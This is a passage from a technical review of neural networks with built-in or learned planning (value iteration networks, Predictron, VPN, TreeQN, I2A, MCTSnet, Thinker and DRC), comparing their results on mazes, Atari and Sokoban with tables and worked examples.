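As before, the sum runs over the cell and its eight neighbours. The weights T now depend on the cell x, so a move can have a different effect next to a wall. A single convolution computes T for each cell from the 3×3 patch of map around it. The convolution needs only 324 weights because it uses the same ones across the whole map.

Two further changes make the network trainable. The first is a *softmax*, a function that turns the nine weights for each action into positive numbers that add up to 1, so each sweep averages the neighbouring values instead of amplifying them. Without the softmax, weights adding up to 1.01 would multiply a value by about 4 × 10²¹ over 5,000 sweeps.

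The second is an extra loss on the intermediate layers. During training, DT-VIN measures the error at the last layer, as usual, and also at every tenth layer once there have been enough sweeps for information to travel from the goal to the start. For a route of 37 steps in a network of 600 layers, the loss covers the moves the network would choose at layers 40, 50, 60 and so on up to 600. It leaves out layer 30 because 30 sweeps are too few for information to travel 37 steps. Outside training, only the last layer's output is used.

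Wang and colleagues compared the designs on larger mazes with moves in four directions. The table shows each network's success rate at its best depth.

| Maze | Shortest route | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35×35 | 1–100 steps | 68.41% | 95.71% | 90.67% | 100.00% |
| 35×35 | 100–200 | 0% | 0.39% | 65.50% | 99.99% |
| 35×35 | 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 54.40% | 99.77% |
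| 100×100 | 1–600 | 45.05% | 75.72% | 69.12% | 99.98% |
| 100×100 | 600–1,200 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.56% |
| 100×100 | 1,200–1,800 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.65% |

### How fair the comparison is

GPPN's scores of zero on the 100×100 mazes are weaker evidence against it than they appear. DT-VIN ran there with 5,000 layers, but GPPN ran with only 600 because it needs so much memory to train. Even on 35×35 mazes, 600 layers of GPPN used 182 gigabytes, compared with 53.3 for DT-VIN. With kernels 3 cells wide, 600 layers are too few to carry information from the goal along a route of 1,000 steps. Wider kernels would have carried it farther, and Lee and colleagues had found that GPPN worked best with them, but Wang and colleagues tried none wider than 5 cells in this comparison.

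The 35×35 mazes are a fairer test of depth because all the networks could use up to 600 layers, twice the length of the longest routes. GPPN still solved almost none of the routes over 100 steps, so too few layers cannot explain that failure.

DT-VIN had another advantage in training, since its extra loss uses the length of the shortest route. This is not secret information, because anyone can count the steps in the example routes. But GPPN trained without the extra loss, which might have helped it too. To see what each change contributed, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time from a 600-layer DT-VIN on the 35×35 mazes:

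- **Kernels computed from the map.** With one fixed set of kernels for every cell, success fell sharply, even though the network still had the extra loss. Knowing the route lengths therefore does not rescue an ordinary VIN.
- **Softmax.** Without it, the gradients exploded and the network failed on every task.
- **Extra loss.** Without it, success fell. Applying the loss to all layers regardless of route length was worse than leaving it out, presumably because it penalised early layers for not knowing what they could not yet know.
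- **Depth.** Networks with 100 or 300 layers did worse on the longest routes than the one with 600.

The gain comes from several changes combined. The computed kernels let the network represent walls, and the other changes let gradient descent use those kernels. Hyper-VIN had computed its kernels from the map six years earlier and did worse than the VIN it was meant to improve. The two designs differ in other details, but the contrast supports Lee and colleagues' suspicion that training difficulties were hiding the benefit of the built-in algorithm.

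The Highway VIN experiments remain the best evidence that this benefit is real, because GPPN had the same choice of depths and none of the networks used route lengths in its loss. They don't show that a general recurrent layer can't plan over long distances, because Highway VIN had training aids designed for deep value iteration, while GPPN had only its gates. The version of the DT-VIN study published in 2025 adds continuous control and lunar rover navigation, but nobody appears to have trained GPPN with both the extra loss and enough layers for the longest routes.

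The memory limit may be avoidable. Ordinary backpropagation stores the result of every layer. *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* proposes a method for VIN and its variants that runs sweeps until the values stop changing, then calculates the gradient from those final values alone. The backward pass therefore needs the same compute and memory however many sweeps the planner runs. A GPPN could train this way only if its state also stopped changing, which an LSTM doesn't guarantee.

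General networks can benefit from great depth under other kinds of training. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Javali and colleagues (2025) found that using up to 1,024 layers, instead of the usual two to five, greatly improved agents that learned to reach goals without demonstrations or rewards. Those agents faced different tasks, however, so the result doesn't show whether better training would enable GPPN to solve a long maze.

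## Networks that unroll a learned model: the Predictron, value prediction networks and TreeQN

GPPN and the VIN family update every cell of a map at every step. The Predictron, value prediction networks and TreeQN, all from 2017, need no map and work more like forward search. They start from the current situation and unroll a learned model for a few imagined steps, all inside the network. The imagined states are *abstract* sets of numbers whose meaning comes from training the network, mostly to predict rewards and values. XLVIN later extended this approach.

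### The Predictron

Situations that unfold without any choices, such as the movement of the balls after a pool shot, are standardly described as Markov reward processes, which are MDPs without actions. An MDP also becomes a Markov reward process when the agent follows a fixed policy. *The Predictron* (Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2017) presents a network that predicts values in such processes. The network can estimate how well a given policy will do, but it does not choose actions.

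An encoder first turns the input into an abstract state. A *core* then takes this state and produces the next one, along with an internal reward r and an internal discount γ, and repeats this up to K times. At every state, the network also estimates v, the total reward still to come. Stopping after k imagined steps gives the k-step return:

gₖ = r₁ + γ₁ (r₂ + γ₂ (… + γₖ₋₁ (rₖ + γₖ vₖ) …))

With no imagined steps, g₀ is just v₀, the estimate that a model-free network would make. The Predictron mixes the estimates from all depths, using a learned number λₖ between 0 and 1 at each state:

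g = Σ wₖ gₖ, where wₖ = (1 − λₖ) λ₀ λ₁ … λₖ₋₁ for k < K, and w_K = λ₀ λ₁ … λ_K₋₁

A λ of 0 stops the calculation at that depth, and a λ of 1 passes all the weight to deeper steps. Suppose v₀ is 0.5, the first step predicts a reward of 0.2 and a state worth 0.6, and the second predicts no reward and a state worth 1. With both discounts at 0.9, the three estimates are 0.5, 0.74 and 1.01. If λ₀ is 0.8 and λ₁ is 0.5, their weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the network outputs 0.80.

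Training moves the network's estimate at each depth closer to the return that actually followed. An imagined step need not last as long as a real one. A single step could take an imagined agent to the far end of a corridor, provided the predicted return was correct. Researchers later named this property value equivalence, and MuZero uses a similar kind of model.

In the first experiment, the network received a 13×13 maze and a starting position and had to mark every cell that a fixed policy would visit. The training targets showed each finished route but not the order of its moves. The predictions were almost perfect. Successive imagined steps filled in the route from the start, often several moves at a time. An easy route took two steps, and harder ones took more. Silver and colleagues wrote that "sequential plans emerged spontaneously". But because the policy was fixed, the network had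 learned to simulate a route and had no alternatives to search through.

Two harder tasks showed which parts of the design mattered. In one, the network had to say which cells on the diagonal of a 20×20 maze were connected to the bottom-right corner. In the other, it watched five frames of simulated pool and made 280 predictions about collisions, pockets and the positions of four balls over various time spans. Silver and colleagues switched three features on and off in every combination:

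- **Internal rewards and discounts.** Fixing the rewards at 0 and the discounts at 1 turns the core into an ordinary stack of layers with a value at the end. Learning them instead improved the predictions greatly.
- **λ-weights.** Mixing the depths worked better than using only the deepest estimate, especially in pool. Different kinds of prediction settled on different depths, and forcing them all to share one λ made the results worse.
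- **Usage weighting.** Training each depth in proportion to its weight in the final answer reduced the error further.

The Predictron also beat conventional deep networks at every depth from 2 to 16 imagined steps, whether or not the steps shared weights. Its advantage therefore did not depend on sharing weights, which had clearly helped VIN. A Predictron with 1.27 million parameters beat a conventional network with 4.85 million, so the advantage did not come from size either.

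Better predictions also led to better choices when an outside program used them to select shots in pool. For each position, the program considered 256 possible shots and took the one with the highest predicted chance of pocketing a ball. Over 50 games, the Predictron's predictions led to 27 pocketed balls, compared with 10 for an equally deep convolutional network.

Having several estimates of the same value is useful in itself. Silver and colleagues trained the Predictron on mazes without giving it the answers, by pulling the estimate at each depth towards the combined estimate, and this made the Predictron more accurate. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) treats disagreement between the estimates as a sign that the agent lacks knowledge of a situation, rather than training the agent to reduce it.

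### Value prediction networks

To choose between actions, a network has to imagine a different future for each. Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, gave the model an extra input, the *option* that the agent is considering. An option is a course of action that can last several steps, such as walking to the next junction. From a state s and an option o, the value prediction network (VPN) predicts the reward r, the discount γ and the next state s′. It then scores the option by looking d steps ahead:

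Q_d(s, o) = r + γ V_d(s′)

V_d(s) = (1/d) V(s) + ((d − 1)/d) maxₒ Q_d₋₁(s, o)

For d = 1, the second formula reduces to V(s), the network's direct estimate. For larger d, it averages the estimates from all depths along the best sequence of options, weighting them equally, whereas the Predictron learns its weights. To save computation, VPN explores only the four most promising options at each of the first three steps and the single best option after that.

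During training, VPN predicts the rewards, discounts and values along the sequence of options that the agent took. Each imagined step therefore corresponds to a real one, although the network does not have to predict observations. The agent uses tree search to choose options and compute target values, but the error is not backpropagated through the search.

Oh and colleagues tested VPN on Collect, a small maze in which the agent has 20 steps to pick up as many items as possible. Finding the best route requires comparing many orders in which to collect the items. They compared VPN with the Deep Q-Network (DQN), DeepMind's model-free design, which outputs a value for each action directly. They also compared it with an agent that planned in the same way but used a model that predicted the next observation. The table gives average rewards. The last column shows results for a version in which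 items moved at random and options sometimes repeated.

| Method | Standard mazes | Fewer items | More walls | Random movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the nearest item | 8.61 | 5.13 | 7.79 | 7.58 |
| Exhaustive search | 9.71 | 5.82 | 8.98 | 7.64 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 4.57 | 7.08 | 7.85 |
| VPN, 1 step | 8.94 | 4.92 | 7.64 | 7.84 |
| Observation model, 5 steps | 9.30 | 5.45 | 8.36 | 7.55 |
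| VPN, 5 steps | 9.29 | 5.43 | 8.31 | 8.11 |

The networks had not trained with fewer items or more walls. In those mazes, DQN and the one-step VPN did worse than simply taking the nearest item, while the five-step VPN still did better. Random movement hurt the observation model most. It tended to predict a blurred average of the possible futures, and the value of an average picture is not the average of the values. (Exhaustive search did poorly there too, because it assumed that nothing would move.)

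Oh and colleagues also varied the depth of the search after training. A VPN trained with more than two steps of search usually did better when it searched deeper than it had in training. With only one step, networks trained on deeper searches did worse than those trained on shallow ones, so they evidently relied on the search to choose actions.

The Atari results are harder to interpret. VPN looked three steps ahead, about half a second of play, and beat DQN on seven of nine games. Oh and colleagues thought the lookahead might have helped the agent choose actions, but they also suggested that predicting several future rewards could have taught the network a better representation of the screen, or that the search could have produced more accurate training targets. Either of these last two effects would help even if the agent never searched during play.

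### TreeQN and ATreeC

In *TreeQN and ATreeC*, Farquhar, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2017) removed the difference between training and play by making the whole tree part of the network. TreeQN replaces the last layers of a DQN.

1. **Encode.** Convolutional layers turn the screen into an abstract state z.
2. **Expand.** One layer predicts the changes that happen whatever the agent does, and a separate layer for each action adds that action's effect. The network does this for every action, then for every action from each resulting state, down to a fixed depth. All branches use the same weights.
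3. **Predict.** The network estimates the reward r for each action and the value V of each state.
4. **Back up.** It combines these numbers from the leaves to the root.

The backup uses these formulas:

Q(z, a) = r(z, a) + γ U(z′)

U(z) = V(z) at a leaf, and (1 − λ) V(z) + λ b(Q(z, ·)) elsewhere

b(x) = Σ xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ)

Here z′ is the predicted state after action a. The function b is a soft maximum, an average that gives most of the weight to the highest number.

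Suppose there are two actions, left and right, and the tree has depth 2. Let γ be 0.9 and λ be 0.8. The network makes these predictions for the second move:

| Moves | Reward for the second move | Value of the final state | Q of the second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| left, right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| right, right | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |

After a first move left, the soft maximum of 1 and 0 is 0.73. After a first move right, the soft maximum of 0 and 3 is 2.86. The network also estimates the values of these two middle states directly, say as 0.5 and 1. Mixing them in gives 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.73 = 0.68 on the left and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 2.86 = 2.49 on the right. If the first move left earns an immediate reward of 1 and the first move right earns nothing, the final scores are 1 + 0.9 × 0.68 = 1.62 for left and 0.9 × 2.49 = 2.24 for right. The agent goes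 right and gives up the immediate reward.

The soft maximum lets every branch learn from every example. An ordinary maximum would have given similar scores here, but it would have passed the error signal only to the highest-scoring branch in each comparison. ATreeC uses the same tree but converts the final scores into probabilities and learns by A2C, a model-free method that trains a policy alongside a separate value estimate.

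#### Tying the tree to reality

Nothing described so far forces an imagined state to resemble the real future. To encourage this resemblance, Farquhar and colleagues tried two *grounding losses*, which are extra penalties during training. If the agent goes right twice, the reward loss compares the rewards predicted along the "right, right" branch with those the agent received. The state loss compares the imagined state at the end of that branch with the encoding of the real screen after the two moves.

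On the Atari game Seaquest, a moderate reward loss improved the score, but the state loss did not help. Farquhar and colleagues suggested that predicting rewards helps because rewards are part of the value the network outputs, whereas matching states is a separate task that can interfere with learning that value. All their later experiments kept the reward loss and dropped the state loss, so the trees were trained to predict real rewards, but their internal states could represent anything that helped.

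#### Results

The first test was a box-pushing puzzle on an 8×8 grid, modelled on Sokoban, the game on which Guez and colleagues later tested ATreeC. The agent earned rewards for pushing boxes onto goals and lost points for entering obstacles or pushing boxes onto them. TreeQN learned faster than DQN and reached clearly better scores. A tree of depth 1 helped a lot, and depths 2 and 3 helped more. ATreeC beat both A2C and TreeQN, but its depth made little difference, partly because its scores were already close to the maximum.

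Farquhar and colleagues added two controls to the Atari experiments. DQN-Wide doubles the size of the state. DQN-Deep adds two layers with tied weights, which makes it much like a TreeQN that follows one branch and predicts no rewards. The table gives the best average score each network reached during training.

| Game | VPN | DQN | DQN-Wide | DQN-Deep | TreeQN, depth 1 | TreeQN, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
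| Alien | 1,429 | 1,969 | 2,187 | 1,906 | 2,321 | 2,497 |
| Amidar | 641 | 1,033 | 1,074 | 825 | 1,030 | 1,170 |
| Crazy Climber | 54,119 | 71,623 | 91,380 | 53,101 | 107,983 | 104,932 |
| Enduro | 382 | 625 | 682 | 745 | 800 | 825 |
| Frostbite | 3,811 | 3,968 | 3,493 | 493 | 2,254 | 581 |
| Krull | 15,930 | 7,860 | 6,603 | 8,605 | 10,836 | 11,035 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,689 | 2,774 | 3,061 | 2,410 | 3,030 | 3,277 |
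| Q*Bert | 14,517 | 14,468 | 15,794 | 15,094 | 15,688 | 15,970 |
| Seaquest | 5,628 | 3,465 | 3,909 | 3,575 | 9,302 | 8,241 |

TreeQN with depth 2 beat VPN on seven games, although VPN's figures average only its best five runs and TreeQN's average all five of its runs. Scores on the two exceptions, Frostbite and Krull, varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Most of the gain over DQN came at depth 1, where the network looks one action ahead. Increasing the depth to 2 raised the score on six games, usually by little, and lowered it on three.

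ATreeC benefited even less from depth. With depth 1, it beat A2C on seven games and roughly matched it on the other two, but increasing the depth to 2 lowered its score on six of the nine.

### Whether the tree works as a tree

A trained TreeQN always expands its branches and compares them, because its code requires it. This is why Hubinger and colleagues could call it an optimiser by design. But comparing branches is planning in the ordinary sense only if the branches represent real futures. They could instead serve as extra layers with shared weights, which training adjusts in whatever way improves the scores at the root.

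Farquhar and colleagues inspected trained trees and found that the scores sometimes matched intuition, with sensible sequences of actions above poor ones. But the agent frequently did not follow the highest-scoring branch. That alone doesn't prove that the branch was meaningless, because the agent builds a new tree after every move, and even a planner with an accurate model may change its plan when it can see one step further. VPN also departs from its first plan in Collect, where its search clearly helps. Still, given this finding and the lack of any benefit from the state loss, there is little reason to read a TreeQN branch as a forecast.

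TreeQN with depth 2 beat DQN-Deep on all nine games, so extra depth and tied weights alone do not explain its scores. DQN-Deep lacks both the branches and the reward predictions, but TreeQN's strong results at depth 1 suggest that its advantage comes from the reward predictions. Farquhar and colleagues credit the splitting of each value into an immediate reward and the value of the next state. The Predictron's largest gain came from the same split, in a network without branches.

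This split does not help in every setting. In Deac and colleagues' XLVIN experiments, the single-value planner was ATreeC, which only slightly outscored the model-free network on CartPole. On two other control tasks with little data, both networks stayed at the lowest possible score. On a third, landing a spacecraft, ATreeC scored slightly lower than the model-free network, 84.0 against 90.5. With so little data, the rewards and values that ATreeC compares in its tree are unreliable, which is the bottleneck XLVIN was designed to avoid.

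A tree can also make training more stable. In *SoftTreeMax*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2023) expanded the tree with a real Atari simulator, so its states were real rather than predicted, and applied a learned network only at the leaves. Their agent beat PPO, a standard model-free method, on every game they tried, by up to five times. They traced the advantage to the gradient, the estimate of how to change the policy. Methods such as PPO compute it from noisy samples of play, and averaging over many leaves reduces the noise. They proved that the gradient's variance can shrink exponentially with the depth of the tree, and in their experiments it fell about a thousandfold.

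Within almost every game, the tree depths with lower variance also tended to have higher scores, but the experiments did not separate the effect of lower variance from the benefit of looking ahead. Deeper trees were not always better within each agent's week of training, since they take longer to compute. ATreeC learns by a related method and also updates its network through every leaf, so some of its advantage over A2C may come from smoother training.

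Changing the environment gives a clearer test of whether an agent plans. In *Differentiable Tree Search Network*, Mittal and Lee (2024) used the same 1,000 recorded routes to train each agent to leave a hall with two exits and reach a target outside, then closed one exit. The table gives the agents' success rates.

| Agent | Two exits | One exit |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free network | 94.5% | 47.1% |
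| TreeQN, depth 2 | 95.4% | 51.8% |
| Search with a separately trained model | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| D-TSN | 99.0% | 99.3% |

TreeQN did barely better than the network with no tree. This may be because it looks only two steps ahead, so on a 20×20 grid the value estimate has to cover nearly the whole route. A full tree quickly becomes too large to deepen. With 18 actions, it has 324 leaves at depth 2 and 5,832 at depth 3, and Mittal and Lee ran out of memory at depth 3.

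D-TSN keeps a list of unexpanded states and makes ten expansions in all, favouring the states with the highest total of rewards so far plus estimated value. If it always chose the highest total, a tiny change in the weights could produce a different tree and a sudden jump in the error, which would make training harder. D-TSN therefore picks states at random, with a higher probability for higher totals, and learns from the expected error.

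D-TSN also used both kinds of grounding loss in training, one for states and one for rewards. Without them, its success rate with one exit fell to 91.1%, still far above TreeQN's, so a search can generalize to a new layout even when no extra loss ties its states to those of the real environment. Farquhar and colleagues had found no benefit from the state loss, but Mittal and Lee removed both losses at once, so the gain they measured could have come from the reward loss.

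Mittal and Lee then gave the trained agents more search than they had used in training. With one exit, going from 10 expansions to 50 raised D-TSN's success rate from 99.3% to 99.6%, but lowered the rate from 86.9% to 80.4% for the agent whose model had been trained separately, as errors in its model built up. If D-TSN's tree were only extra layers fitted to 10 expansions, adding 40 more would probably have hurt its performance. Farquhar and colleagues trained a separate TreeQN for each depth, so their results don't show how a trained network performs with more search.

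## Agents that learn how to use a simulator or a search tree

TreeQN and D-TSN learn the numbers in a search tree but use hand-written formulas to turn those numbers into a decision. Several other designs give the agent a simulator or a tree and train it to use it. The agent may learn how to interpret an imagined future, which futures to imagine, or when imagining is worth the time. These agents still have built-in planning, because people gave them a model and a way to run it. But they learn part of the search, so researchers can compare that part with hand-written searches.

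### I2A: learning to interpret rollouts

A conventional planner adds up the rewards its model predicts and trusts the total, which is risky when the model makes mistakes. Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017), in *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead passed whole rollouts to a network that could learn which parts to use. Their agent, I2A, has four main parts:

1. **Environment model.** A convolutional network takes the current screen and an action, and predicts the next screen and the reward. It trains beforehand on the play of a partly trained model-free agent, and its weights then stay fixed.
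2. **Rollout policy.** The agent imagines one rollout for each possible first action, and a small network picks the later actions. This network learns to imitate the full agent, so the rollouts resemble what the agent would really do.
3. **Rollout encoder.** An LSTM reads the predicted screens and rewards of each rollout, from last to first, and condenses them into a list of numbers.
4. **Model-free path.** An ordinary convolutional network reads only the real screen.

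The final layers take the encoded rollouts and the output of the model-free path, and compute a probability for each action. The designers fixed the number and length of the rollouts and required the agent to run them before every move. The agent learns which actions to simulate after the first one in each rollout and how to use the results.

Weber and colleagues tested I2A on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. Each level was a newly generated 10×10 room with four boxes. I2A solved 85% of levels with five-step rollouts. A standard model-free network solved less than 60% after a billion training steps, and a version of it with layers twice as wide solved 70%.

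I2A also does more computation per move than these networks. To control for this, Weber and colleagues built a *copy-model* agent, whose model just returns the screen it was given, so every frame of a rollout is the same. This agent matched I2A in architecture, trainable weights and computation but did far worse on Sokoban, so the information in the rollouts mattered for that task. In a small version of Pac-Man with ordinary scoring, however, the copy-model agent beat I2A by 919 points to 859. When the task was changed to hunting ghosts, I2A won by 334 to 33.

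Weber and colleagues then gave I2A a deliberately poor model, a smaller network whose errors built up until objects went missing or appeared twice. I2A did about as well as it had with the good model. They compared it with a simpler agent that had no encoder and chose actions by adding their predicted rewards to an estimate of the final state's value. This agent roughly matched the standard model-free network when it used the good model, but its performance collapsed with the poor one.

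Weber and colleagues infer that the encoder can learn to use the early steps of a rollout and ignore the later ones, but they did not examine the encoder to confirm this. I2A also had a model-free path that the simpler agent lacked, which could have helped it when its rollouts were bad. But the copy-model agent also had that path and still did far worse than I2A, so even the poor model's rollouts must have been useful.

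Longer rollouts helped, with diminishing returns. Three steps were clearly better than one, five were better than three, and 15 raised the success rate above 90%. Solving a level takes about 50 moves, so even 15-step rollouts covered only part of a solution. A short rollout can still show that a push would leave a box stuck against a wall.

To solve 87% of levels, I2A needed about 1,400 model steps per level, while MCTS with an exact simulator needed about 25,000. But this version of MCTS had no learned policy to suggest moves, and its value estimates came from the play of an agent that solved only about 60% of levels.

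### MCTSnet: a learned version of every step

In *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (2018), Guez, Weber and colleagues kept the order of operations in MCTS but replaced each operation with a network. Each node in MCTSnet stores 128 numbers instead of visit counts and average returns, and training determines what those numbers represent.

| Step | Ordinary MCTS | MCTSnet |
|---|---|---|
| Select | A formula weighs average returns against numbers of tries | A network reads the node's memory and gives each action a probability |
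| Evaluate | Random play or a value estimate scores the new state | A network turns the new state into a memory |
| Back up | The return changes the averages along the path | A network revises each parent's memory using its child's |
| Choose a move | The program takes the most-tried action | A network turns the root's memory into action probabilities |

MCTSnet learned by imitating ordinary MCTS, which ran about 2,000 simulations per move and solved about 92% of 250,000 levels. The loss was higher when MCTSnet gave less probability to the move that ordinary MCTS chose.

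Backpropagation can adjust the evaluation, backup and readout networks, but selection is a discrete choice, as in D-TSN, and has no gradient. Guez and colleagues therefore trained the selection network with REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method. The network samples its choices at random, and training makes a choice more likely if the search that followed gave a good answer.

This signal is very noisy because dozens of choices contribute to one answer. MCTSnet can give an answer after any simulation, and Guez and colleagues used this to reduce the noise. They credited the choices in each simulation with the improvements from that simulation onward, giving less weight to later ones. Suppose the loss is 0.9 after the first simulation, 1.0 after the second and 0.4 after the third, and each later simulation counts half as much as the one before. The choices in the second simulation made the answer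 slightly worse, but their credit is −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2 because the third simulation improved it.

With 25 simulations per move, MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with a learned value network solved about 30% with the same number of simulations, and needed about 20 times as many to match MCTSnet. The fairer comparison is with a stronger version of MCTS that also had a learned policy, which solved about 65%.

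Some of MCTSnet's success came from distilling a much longer search, but its own simulations also contributed. The same network did worse when Guez and colleagues gave it a sham simulator in which actions had no effect. Learned selection also helped, but MCTSnet performed reasonably well even with random selection, because its other parts had learned to use whatever the search visited.

### Choosing what to imagine

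I2A and MCTSnet do a set amount of imagining before each move. *Learning model-based planning from scratch* (Pascanu, Li and colleagues, 2017) lets the agent decide how much to do. In its Imagination-Based Planner, a *manager* network chooses at each step whether to act or imagine and, if it imagines, which real or imagined state to start from. A *controller* proposes the action, a learned model predicts its result, and an LSTM keeps a record that influences later choices. The designers fixed these roles and the manager's list of options.

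One task was to steer a spaceship to its mothership through the gravity of five planets, firing the engine up to three times. The agent imagined possible firings and refined them. It often used its first two real firings to reach open space, where the planets would pull on it less. When Pascanu and colleagues increased the penalty for each imagined step, the agent imagined less and eventually stopped, and its steering got worse.

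Agents that could either continue an imagined sequence or start again from the present did better than agents that could do only one of these. In small mazes with an exact model, having both options brought the average reward about 25% closer to the optimum. Guez and colleagues doubted that the approach would extend to complex trees, because the planner's memory had no tree structure. They also noted that it had not succeeded on any task as hard as Sokoban.

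*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) showed that an agent could learn to search in Sokoban using a learned model. The agent takes 19 imaginary steps before each real one. In each imaginary step, it picks an action, sees the model's prediction, and either continues from there or returns to the current real state. It must return after five consecutive steps. A standard model-free algorithm trains the agent to choose real and imaginary actions together, and rewards from the real game are enough to teach both.

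The agent gets considerable help from its inputs. These include how often it has tried each action and the average and best returns predicted, statistics inspired by MCTS. They also include the suggestions and value estimates of a *base policy*, which learns to imitate the agent without searching. An agent with a memory could learn without the statistics, but removing the base policy and its values made learning fail.

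Thinker solved about 95% of levels after 50 million frames, compared with 57% for the same algorithm without imaginary steps. Performance fell sharply when random imaginary actions replaced the learned ones, so the agent had learned something useful about what to imagine.

Thinker tended to follow one line of moves until it reached the depth limit or the plan went wrong, for example when an imagined push left a box permanently stuck. Ordinary MCTS instead returns to the root each time it adds a state to the tree. MCTS also usually chooses its real move by how often it tried each one during the search, whereas Thinker's choices followed the best predicted return more closely than the number of tries.

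MCTS needed 1,280 simulations per move to match Thinker when both used the same learned model. This comparison overstates the advantage of the learned search, because Thinker also reads the model's internal state and may get good moves directly from it. Another experiment prevented this by showing the agent only the statistics from the tree, which it built with an exact simulator and a fixed base policy barely better than random. With ten steps per move, the agent performed about as well as MCTS with 60 simulations, so the learned search was still more efficient. However, no agent in this experiment solved more than 30% of levels. Thinker's high scores depended on a base policy that improved along with the search.

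*Thinker* left the agent to discover its own way of searching. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) teaches the search more directly, through supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples). Its agent alternates between proposed actions and predicted observations, and can explore alternatives, return to earlier plans and compare the results before acting.

### Choosing when to imagine

Thinker has to take all 19 imaginary steps even when the next move is obvious. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024), the agent decides when to plan, but planning uses time it could spend moving. The agent, a recurrent network with 100 units, had 20 seconds to reach a goal in a 4×4 maze as many times as it could. A move took 400 milliseconds. A rollout took 120 milliseconds and simulated up to eight moves, using the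 network's own policy and a model it had learned. The network then received the simulated moves as input, along with a signal showing whether they had reached the goal.

Jensen and colleagues fixed the form of a rollout and how long it took, and the network learned when to run one and how to use the result. After training, it ran rollouts on about 30% of its steps, mostly far from the goal and early in each attempt. The 94 human participants also thought longer in these situations. Their thinking times were only weakly correlated with the agent's probability of running a rollout (0.19, or 0.07 after accounting for distance to the goal).

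Further tests showed that the rollouts helped the agent. It collected fewer rewards when Jensen and colleagues blocked the rollouts or shuffled their timing. Forcing it to run more rollouts before it set off shortened its routes, but the effect was much weaker if the results never reached the network, so extra computation alone does not explain the benefit. The agent became more likely to take the first move it had imagined if the rollout reached the goal, and less likely if the rollout failed.

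In *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026), the length of lookahead can also change from move to move, and at a length of zero the agent acts without imagining anything. *When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) studied a simpler choice, between a reactive network and a programmed planner with an exact model. A separate network, the *meta-policy*, chooses between a reactive move and a short, medium or long plan. Its inputs are the reactive network's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own recent choices. Each move takes one unit of time, and computing each step of a plan takes another half unit. The reactive network had trained on only half of the layouts.

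The table gives the average total time, including planning time. The last column shows how often the meta-policy chose to react. Each choice to plan covers several moves, so planning accounts for a larger share of the moves than of the choices.

| Task | Meta-policy | Always react | Best single plan length | Choices to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 44% |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 24% |
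| Moving a robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 51% |
| Continuous navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 20% |

In the box-pushing task, a simplified Sokoban, the meta-policy chose only long plans, since short plans rarely reach far enough to be useful. Without the uncertainty score, its average time on this task rose from 24.3 to 73.9. Across all tasks, it planned less when planning carried a higher penalty or when random errors disturbed the agent's movements, since such errors can spoil a long plan before the agent finishes it.

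### Planning less as the policy improves

Jensen and colleagues found that their networks ran fewer rollouts as training went on, and that smaller networks often ran more rollouts than larger ones that performed equally well. They suggest that planning makes up for limited capacity or experience. Labiosa and Hanna saw planning decline even further when they let the reactive network keep learning from the planner's moves. The meta-policy eventually stopped planning in all three tasks they tested this way.

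Learning was easier for their reactive network, however, because each task normally used only about 20 layouts, few enough to learn good moves for all of them. Jensen and colleagues drew their mazes from about 270 million possibilities, and training covered about 3% of these. Their agents still ran rollouts after eight million training episodes.

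## Built-in planners against general recurrent networks on Sokoban

Thinker, MCTSnet and I2A all had a model in which to try out moves. In their 2019 study of model-free planning, Guez and colleagues tested DRC, a network that had no such model and was made only of standard parts. They trained it on Sokoban and compared it with three built-in planners. After a billion steps of training, DRC solved 99% of new levels and the best of the planners solved 84%. However, the planners had handicaps that are not apparent from these figures.

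### Why the game needs foresight

A Sokoban player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. The order of the pushes matters too. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) describes a level in which an agent that moves box C first later blocks box B's path to its target while pushing box A. Moving box A first leaves room for the others.

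The player sees the whole board, so the difficulty is in working out the consequences of moves. Sokoban is PSPACE-hard on boards of unlimited size, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving it. Small boards are also hard. In *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018) ran an unguided search on 1,000 levels of the kind used here. The search could examine up to 100,000 positions per level, and it solved 88 levels.

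The 10×10 levels have four boxes, as I2A's did, and an outer ring of wall. The agent earns 10 for solving the level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target, loses 1 for each box it pushes off again, and pays a small penalty per step. It has 120 steps. Guez and colleagues released their levels, now called Boxoban, in three grades:

- **Unfiltered:** 900,000 training levels straight from the generator, plus separate test levels.
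- **Medium:** 450,000 training levels, plus test levels, that a DRC(1,1) failed to solve in ten attempts. This network lost its memory after every move.
- **Hard:** 3,332 levels that a DRC(3,3) trained on the other two grades failed to solve in ten attempts.

The grades therefore measure what is difficult for a DRC, which need not be what is difficult for other methods.

### The DRC network

DRC(D,N) stacks D ConvLSTM modules and runs the stack N times before each move.

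1. A small convolutional network turns the picture of the board into a grid of features, i.
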